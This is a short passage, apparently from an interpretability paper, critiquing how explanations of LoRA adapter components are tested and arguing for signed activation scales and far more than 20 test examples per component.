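A plain LoRA component's activation is almost never zero, so predicting its size and sign is a better test than predicting whether the component activates. Van der Ben and colleagues' simulation prompt uses a scale from 0 to 10 for each text, but an adapter would need a scale that includes negative numbers. Papers that highlight individual components also need to test each one on many more than 20 examples. Random guessing gets at least 15 of 20 yes-or-no answers right about 2% of the time, so about nine of 448 components with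 meaningless descriptions would score 0.75 or higher.
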